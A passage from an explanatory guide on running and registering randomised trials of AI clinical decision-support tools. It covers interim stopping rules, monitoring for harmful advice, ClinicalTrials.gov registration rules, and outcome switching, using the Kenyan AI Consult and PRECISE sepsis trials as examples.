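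The result applies to patients whose care changed because of the tool. It doesn't predict what would happen if a clinic required every officer to follow the tool's advice. Gamble and colleagues want the analysis plan to define adherence in advance and to include any such analysis.

### When to stop a trial

A *data monitoring committee* is an independent group that reviews a trial's data as they accumulate and can recommend changing or stopping the trial. The Kenyan trial's five-member committee reviewed safety early, after 1,000 patients. The investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the committee within 48 hours of learning of it.

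At the trial's final rates, the first 1,000 patients would have had about 21 treatment failures and three hospital admissions or deaths, so the review could have detected only a very large problem. The trial recruited an average of 1,000 patients every nine days, so another 1,600 would have joined by the time the first 1,000 had all finished 14 days of follow-up. A trial that enrols this quickly should either pause for its first review or give the committee results within days.

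Repeated looks at the data also raise the risk of a false positive. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* puts this risk at about 19% for five looks at the usual 5% level. The standard calculation for equally spaced looks gives 14%, still nearly three times the intended rate. The Haybittle–Peto rule, a common remedy, requires a very small *p*-value, such as 0.001, at each interim look. The final test can then stay close to the 5% level.

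The ward-alert trial could use these rules at a review halfway through, when each group has 3,850 flagged patients. The last column assumes that 12% of control patients have died.

| Reason to stop | Rule | Death rate on alert wards that would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | *p* below 0.001 | About 9.2% or lower |
| Harm | *p* below 0.01 | About 14.4% or higher |
| Futility | Less than a 10% chance of a significant final result, even if the alerts work as well as planned | 12%, for example, which leaves a chance of about 4% |

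The rule for harm is looser because the committee needs less proof to withdraw an unproven tool than to declare that it works. Even so, the alert wards would have about 90 extra deaths before the rule applied. The committee should therefore check for harm more often than for benefit. If it finds a clear mechanism of harm, such as nurses missing urgent calls while they answer pages, it should act without waiting for statistical significance.

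Before stopping a trial for futility, the monitoring committee should check how many pages led to a visit. If the phones have failed, repairing them may make more sense than ending the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues set no rule for stopping early for benefit, on the grounds that the tool advised clinicians and didn't manage patients itself. That reason isn't convincing, because advice can also save lives. But enrolment took only 12 weeks, so stopping early would have spared few patients from being in the control group. A trial lasting years needs such a rule.

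### Failed alerts and harms of omission

The committee meets too rarely to catch technical faults, so someone has to watch the system daily. In the earlier example, the ward alerts produced 2,000 pages a year, or between five and six a day. A day without a page would happen by chance only once or twice a year, so the team should investigate whenever it happens. Sending a page about a simulated patient every hour would reveal a broken system sooner.

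Advice can do harm through what it leaves out as well as what it recommends. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when officers had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool. Physicians judged 115 of the answers (7.8%) potentially harmful. The most common problems were an inappropriate drug (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37). Officers fully or partly adopted the potentially harmful advice in 67 cases. In 118 other cases, the tool helped them remove a risk from their original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

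A monitoring team should therefore count how often the tool gives harmful advice and how often clinicians act on it, without waiting for injuries. It should also review cases in which the tool raised no concern. The safety panel in the later trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts, but that review can't show how often a green signal reassured an officer who had missed something dangerous. On the hospital wards, the team can make the equivalent check by comparing deaths on alert and control wards among patients whose score never reached 70. More of these patients may die on alert wards if staff there come to assume that a patient is safe when no page arrives.

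### Why finding no difference in rare harms doesn't show safety

The University of Birmingham's announcement of the Kenyan results calls the tool safe, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. When an event occurs in none of *n* patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 4,693 patients, that is about one in 1,560. If clinics used the tool for a million visits, the trial's results would be consistent with serious harm to anywhere from zero to about 640 patients. This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused, and harms of omission are particularly hard to recognise.

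The safety analysis should include as many patients as possible. The article reports 33 serious adverse events, but the comparison between groups includes only 31 patients. Either two patients had both a hospital admission and a separately recorded death, or the exclusions removed some of the events. With so few events, investigators should list each event by group, including those in patients excluded from the main analysis.

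## Registering the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov

An analysis plan protects a trial only if outsiders can tell when the investigators wrote it. Registration puts the trial's main decisions in a dated public record. ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, also keeps every earlier version of a record, so anyone can see what the investigators changed and when.

If 40 hospitals each test a ward alert that has no effect, about one will find a significant benefit by chance. If only that hospital publishes, readers will see a single trial in which the alert seemed to work. Registering all 40 trials before they start lets readers find the other 39 and ask what happened in them.

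Registration also makes it harder to swap endpoints. If the ward-alert trial found no difference in deaths but shorter hospital stays, the investigators might be tempted to present length of stay as the primary endpoint. The dated record would show that it was registered as one of several secondary endpoints. This matters because a useless alert has about a 22% chance of appearing to improve at least one of ten independent outcomes, so a team that chooses its endpoint after seeing the results will often find an apparent benefit.

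The registry record is much shorter than the protocol or the statistical analysis plan. For deaths in the ward-alert trial, the three documents would contain:

| Document | What it states about deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Registry record | The primary endpoint is death from any cause within 30 days of the index time |
| Protocol | How the software sets the index time, what staff do after a page, and where the team looks for deaths |
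| Statistical analysis plan | The regression model, the covariates, and what happens when nobody knows whether a patient survived |

US law requires investigators to upload the protocol and analysis plan when they post results. Publishing both before enrolment starts is better, because readers can then compare the finished trial with a plan they know was written before it began.

### Which trials the rules cover

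The main US law on trial registration is section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA 801), and a regulation, 42 CFR Part 11, sets out the details. The law covers a controlled trial of AI software if the software is a medical device that needs FDA clearance or approval and the trial has a link to the United States, such as a site at an American hospital. Small feasibility studies are exempt.

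Some decision-support software is not legally a device. In 2016 Congress excluded software that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or advises health professionals
- it lets them review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A trial that tests only such software falls outside FDAAA 801. The ward alerts probably wouldn't qualify for the exclusion, because the nurse can't check the reasoning behind a page with a bed number and a score. AI Consult would be a closer case in the United States, since it gives written advice that a clinician can compare with the patient's notes. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its scope.

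Even when the law doesn't apply, a funder or journal may require registration. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its own policy, as does the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The BMJ*.

| Rule | Trials it covers | Deadline for registering | Deadline for posting results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDAAA 801 and 42 CFR Part 11 | Most controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except phase 1 drug trials and small device feasibility studies | 21 days after the first participant enrols | One year after the primary completion date, with some permitted delays |
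| NIH policy | All clinical trials with NIH funding, whether or not they test a regulated product | The same | The same |
| ICMJE policy | Trials whose investigators want to publish in a journal that follows the policy | When the first participant enrols, or earlier | None |

The primary completion date is when investigators collect the last data for the primary endpoint. Under the regulation, they must update the record at least once a year, and within 30 days if recruitment stops or the primary completion date changes. The opioid trial at UPMC has NIH funding, so the NIH policy covers it even if its risk flag doesn't count as a device. The journals' definition of a trial includes quality improvement and changes in how hospitals deliver care, so calling a trial of an alert a "quality project" doesn't exempt it from registration.

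Software makers should also check whether the public can see the trial's record. ClinicalTrials.gov normally keeps a device trial's registration private until the FDA clears or approves the device. The sponsor can ask for immediate publication, and should, because the journals want a public record.

### The three weeks between the law and the journals

An investigator can meet the 21-day legal deadline and still break the journals' rule. The difference matters in trials of software, which can enrol patients very quickly. The AI Consult trial enrolled about 113 patients a day. At that rate, nearly 2,400 patients would have joined in the first 21 days, and about 800 of them would have finished their 14 days of follow-up. The legal deadline would have let investigators look at the results for those 800 before registering a primary endpoint.

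The ward-alert team should therefore register before any ward goes live, and preferably before it randomises the wards. Silent-mode testing can come earlier because it doesn't assign anyone to a group. The team should also allow time for the registry's checks. According to Syfrah, a website that copies registry records, the PRECISE team submitted its record on 2 February 2024 and ClinicalTrials.gov published it ten days later.

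### Filling in the record

The main fields for the ward-alert trial could read:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Allocation | Randomized |
| Intervention model | Parallel assignment. Within each of eight hospitals, chance assigns wards to alerts or usual care, with 77 wards in each group overall. |
| Masking | Single (outcomes assessor). Ward staff know their group. The people who check death records do not, and analysts see the groups only as A and B. |
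| Enrolment | 15,400 patients (expected) |
| Eligibility | Adults on participating general wards whose risk score reaches 70 for the first time during their stay |
| Intervention | Deterioration model, version 3.1, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every hour. A score of 70 or more pages a rapid-response nurse, who should examine the patient within 30 minutes. The software sends no further pages about that patient for 12 hours, and gives no score without a full set of vital signs from the past eight hours. |
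| Comparator | Usual care. The same software calculates the score and hides it from everyone giving care. |

Several registration fields are easy to get wrong. The intervention model field has options such as "parallel" and "crossover" but none for a trial that randomises wards, so investigators have to state this in the description beside it. Otherwise, readers would assume that patients were randomised individually and think the trial far more precise than it is. In the enrolment field, investigators first enter the expected number of patients, not wards, and later replace it with the actual number.

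Enrolment can also be ambiguous when a trial has more than one cohort. Gellad and colleagues finished enrolling the 798 patients for their primary analysis in May 2025 but continued to enrol others for secondary analyses until December. The record of such a trial should give both enrolment numbers and state which patients count towards the primary endpoint.

ClinicalTrials.gov has no separate field for a model's version or threshold, so both belong in the description of the intervention. A threshold that determines who joins the trial also belongs under eligibility. For a vendor's language model, the entry should give the exact version identifier, and the team should update it on the day the version changes. A dated entry would have explained how the AI Consult trial could start in April 2025 with a model described as the May release.

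### Vague and exact endpoints

Each outcome has a title, a description and a time frame. If an entry is vague, investigators can choose among several results later.

| | Vague entry | Exact entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Primary: deaths** | | |
| Title | Mortality | Death from any cause within 30 days of the index time |
| Description | Mortality rate | Percentage of enrolled patients who die, in hospital or elsewhere, according to hospital and official death records. The index time is when the patient's score first reaches 70. Each patient counts once, in the group of the ward where that happened. |
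| Time frame | 30 days | From the index time to 30 days later |
| **Secondary: delivery** | | |
| Title | Response to alerts | Assessment within 30 minutes of the index time |
| Description | How quickly staff respond | Percentage of all enrolled patients whom a doctor or rapid-response nurse examines within 30 minutes, using the recorded arrival time. Patients who die first or whom nobody examines count as not assessed. The definition is the same in both groups. |
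| Time frame | Hospital stay | From the index time to 30 minutes later |

The vague mortality entry would fit at least 16 analyses. Investigators could count deaths in hospital or anywhere, start from admission or from the index time, include all patients or only flagged ones, and compare percentages or survival times. Many of the results would be similar, but choosing the most favourable one would still raise the chance of a false positive above 5%.

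Even a carefully defined outcome can be stated inconsistently. In the opioid trial, a patient earns one point for each of three signs of safer prescribing. One sign is a low average daily opioid dose over the preceding seven days. The abstract gives the point for a dose equivalent to 50 mg of morphine or less, but the methods section requires less than 50 mg. A patient taking five 10 mg hydrocodone tablets a day is at exactly 50 mg, and so would earn the point under the abstract's definition but not under the one in the methods section. Checking that the record, protocol and analysis code all use the same rule takes a few minutes.

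### The dates of two real trials

| | PRECISE | AI Consult trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registry | ClinicalTrials.gov, NCT06253585 | Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry, 202502499779176 |
| Registration | Submitted 2 February 2024, public 12 February | February 2025, according to the first six digits of the number |
| Public protocol | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| First patient | 13 June 2024 | 22 April 2025 |
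| Planned enrolment | 2,002 | 9,000 |
| Actual enrolment | 2,012 | 9,691 |
| End | Completed 19 December 2025 | Last patient enrolled 16 July 2025 |

Both teams registered their trials before enrolling the first patient, as the journals require. PRECISE's protocol article appeared three months after enrolment began, so the registry record is better evidence of what the team had planned by June 2024. If the one-year deadline applies to PRECISE, its results are due by 19 December 2026. The investigators have promised to enter them in ClinicalTrials.gov, in *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial*.

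The registry numbers each version of a trial's record. DataLookout's *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* shows that version 10 of another sepsis trial's record raised the number of sites from 19 to 50 and moved the primary completion date back by three months.

Copies of the PRECISE record from different dates show the same kind of progress. MedPath's *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis* lists the trial as suspended, with a target of 2,002 patients. Biotech Hunter's *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis* lists it as recruiting, with completion expected on 31 March 2026. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE)* lists it as finished, with 2,012 patients. The trial ended about three months earlier than expected but enrolled its full number of patients, so there is no sign that the team stopped early because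 it liked the results.

### Where PRECISE's record and protocol differ

| Item | Registry record | Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary endpoint | "Thirty-day mortality" | Death in hospital within 30 days |
| Masking | None | Patients don't know their group |
| Use of a ventilator, kidney replacement therapy or drugs to raise blood pressure | During the hospital stay, up to 30 days | Only if it starts after randomisation |
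| Algorithm | The "vitals trajectory algorithm" | A faster version that uses only the first set of vital signs |

The difference in the primary endpoint matters most. The record gives the primary endpoint as "Thirty-day mortality", with a description that only repeats the title. It lists death in hospital within 30 days, which is almost identical to the protocol's primary endpoint, as a secondary outcome. Anyone who read only the record would conclude that the primary endpoint included deaths after discharge.

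Suppose that within 30 days, 60 of 1,000 control patients die in hospital and 20 die after going home. Among 1,000 patients in the alert group, 45 die in hospital and 35 after going home. Counting only hospital deaths gives a 25% reduction, while counting all deaths gives no difference. Either result could appear in an article as "30-day mortality" and match the registry. The published protocol prevents this because it specified, 15 months before the trial ended, that only hospital deaths count, but readers have to open the protocol to learn that.

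The masking entry looks like a mistake. Emory University (2024) was already calling the trial "single-blinded" in March 2024, and ClinicalTrials.gov lets investigators select participants as the only masked group. The error has little effect on a count of deaths, but it would mislead anyone assessing the trial's risk of bias from the record.

The team also seems to have added a secondary outcome after enrolment began. MedPath's copy of the record, from when the trial was suspended, lists five, while Syfrah's copy, from after the trial was completed, lists six. The earlier five left out both of the protocol's process outcomes, the volume of saline and the percentage of alerts accepted. The record should have included these from the start because they would show whether the alert changed what clinicians did.

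### AI Consult's planned and published endpoints

PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) summarised the plan in plain language before enrolment. The main aim was to reduce the number of patients who returned with unresolved problems or needed emergency care. Researchers would telephone patients on days 3 and 14, and also study satisfaction, prescribing and the care of several common conditions. The published article follows this plan closely.

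According to the summary, the trial would examine whether the tool affected decisions to refer patients for more advanced care, but the article doesn't compare overall referral rates. It covers referrals only for malnourished children and as a possible cause of treatment failure. The trial's clearest positive results were in the quality of clinicians' notes, which the summary doesn't mention.

Neither difference shows that the investigators switched outcomes. A public summary leaves things out, and when PATH (2025) announced the trial's launch, it named treatment plans that follow guidelines as one of the aims. The investigators also posted the full protocol and analysis plan on Zenodo, a public repository, so readers can check the article against them.

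### Changing an endpoint openly

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an endpoint. Gellad and colleagues had to move their primary endpoint earlier because of the schedule for changing record systems. They state this reason, keep the six-month result as a secondary outcome, and mask the analysts until the main models are final. Readers therefore know why the endpoint changed and can compare both results once they are published.

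A team can also publish rules for changes in advance, which makes those changes much easier to trust than ones it thinks of after seeing the data. The PRECISE protocol allowed the monitoring board to suggest a new sample size after three months if the death rate under usual care differed clearly from the expected 6%, for example if it was 9%.

When PATH, the sponsor of the AI Consult trial, commissioned the simulations described earlier, it was considering a larger change, which was to add a reduction in serious adverse events as another primary outcome. The trial's stakeholders decided against it. Agweyu and colleagues date their communication with the two academics who ran the simulations to 25 July 2025, nine days after the last patient enrolled. They write that the simulations used initial results, but they don't say whether those results were divided by group.

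That detail would have mattered if the trial had gone ahead with the new outcome. If the people proposing it knew only the total number of admissions and deaths, they could not have favoured the AI group. If they knew that the AI group was doing better on that outcome, adding it would have been a way of choosing a winner. An update to the registry could have read:

> On [date], the sponsor added hospital admission or death within 14 days as a second primary outcome and raised planned enrolment from 9,000 to [number]. Treatment failure within 14 days remains a primary outcome. The sponsor made these changes because serious events were too rare for the original trial to measure. The people who proposed them had seen the total number of events across both groups, but not the number in each group.

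The team would also have needed approval from the ethics committee, a new version of the protocol and a rule for testing two primary endpoints. The safest test of the new endpoint would have used only patients who enrolled after the change, since nobody could have known their outcomes beforehand. Even though the trial kept its original endpoint, a short note in the registry would have been useful, because readers have to work out what happened from the article's discussion and acknowledgements.

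### How often trials change their outcomes

In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared 323 published trials in three medical specialties with their registry records. Only 147 of the trials had been registered before they ended, with the primary outcome clearly stated. In 46 of these (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The researchers could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

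Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals for *COMPare* (2019) and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The journals had already endorsed guidelines that forbid this, so a rule does little unless editors and reviewers compare the article with the trial's registry record.

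Most of these trials tested drugs and other conventional treatments, so the percentages may not apply to AI trials. But there is little reason to think AI trials are better. In the review of 31 cardiology trials discussed earlier, the reviewers found no registration for four (13%). Investigators also have more choices in AI trials than in most drug trials, because they can change the threshold, the model version and the definition of a successful response as well as the endpoint.

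### What registration cannot do

The registry's staff check that a record is complete and free of obvious errors, but they don't judge whether the design is good. They accepted PRECISE's one-line mortality endpoint and a summary describing Group D as patients "who have a significant mortality benefit from balanced crystalloids", although the trial was designed to test whether they do.

Registration doesn't guarantee publication. Investigators can miss the deadline for reporting results, and a trial outside US law and NIH policy may have no legal deadline at all. The registry also can't show trials that nobody registered, which is a particular risk with software because a hospital can cheaply randomise its own alerts, look at the results and only then decide whether to call the project research. Companies have little incentive to run registered trials, given that reviewers could link only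 34 of 1,357 cleared AI devices to a registered prospective trial.

A *registered report* offers stronger protection. The investigators send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data, so reviewers can ask for a better endpoint while there is still time to change it. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the article whatever the results, provided the investigators follow the plan. They still have to enter the trial in a public registry.

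Registered reports are more common in psychology than in medicine. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is too large for that to explain all of it convincingly.

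The main drawback for AI trials is the delay. *Nature Medicine* received the AI Consult article in December 2025 and accepted it five and a half months later. If a journal took as long to review the plan, the wait would be about twice the trial's 12 weeks of enrolment, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then. The team could use the time to run the model in silent mode, which it needs to do anyway. If the journal can't review the plan quickly enough, the next best option is to publish the full protocol and analysis plan on the day of registration, and ask independent statisticians and clinicians to review both before the first patient joins.
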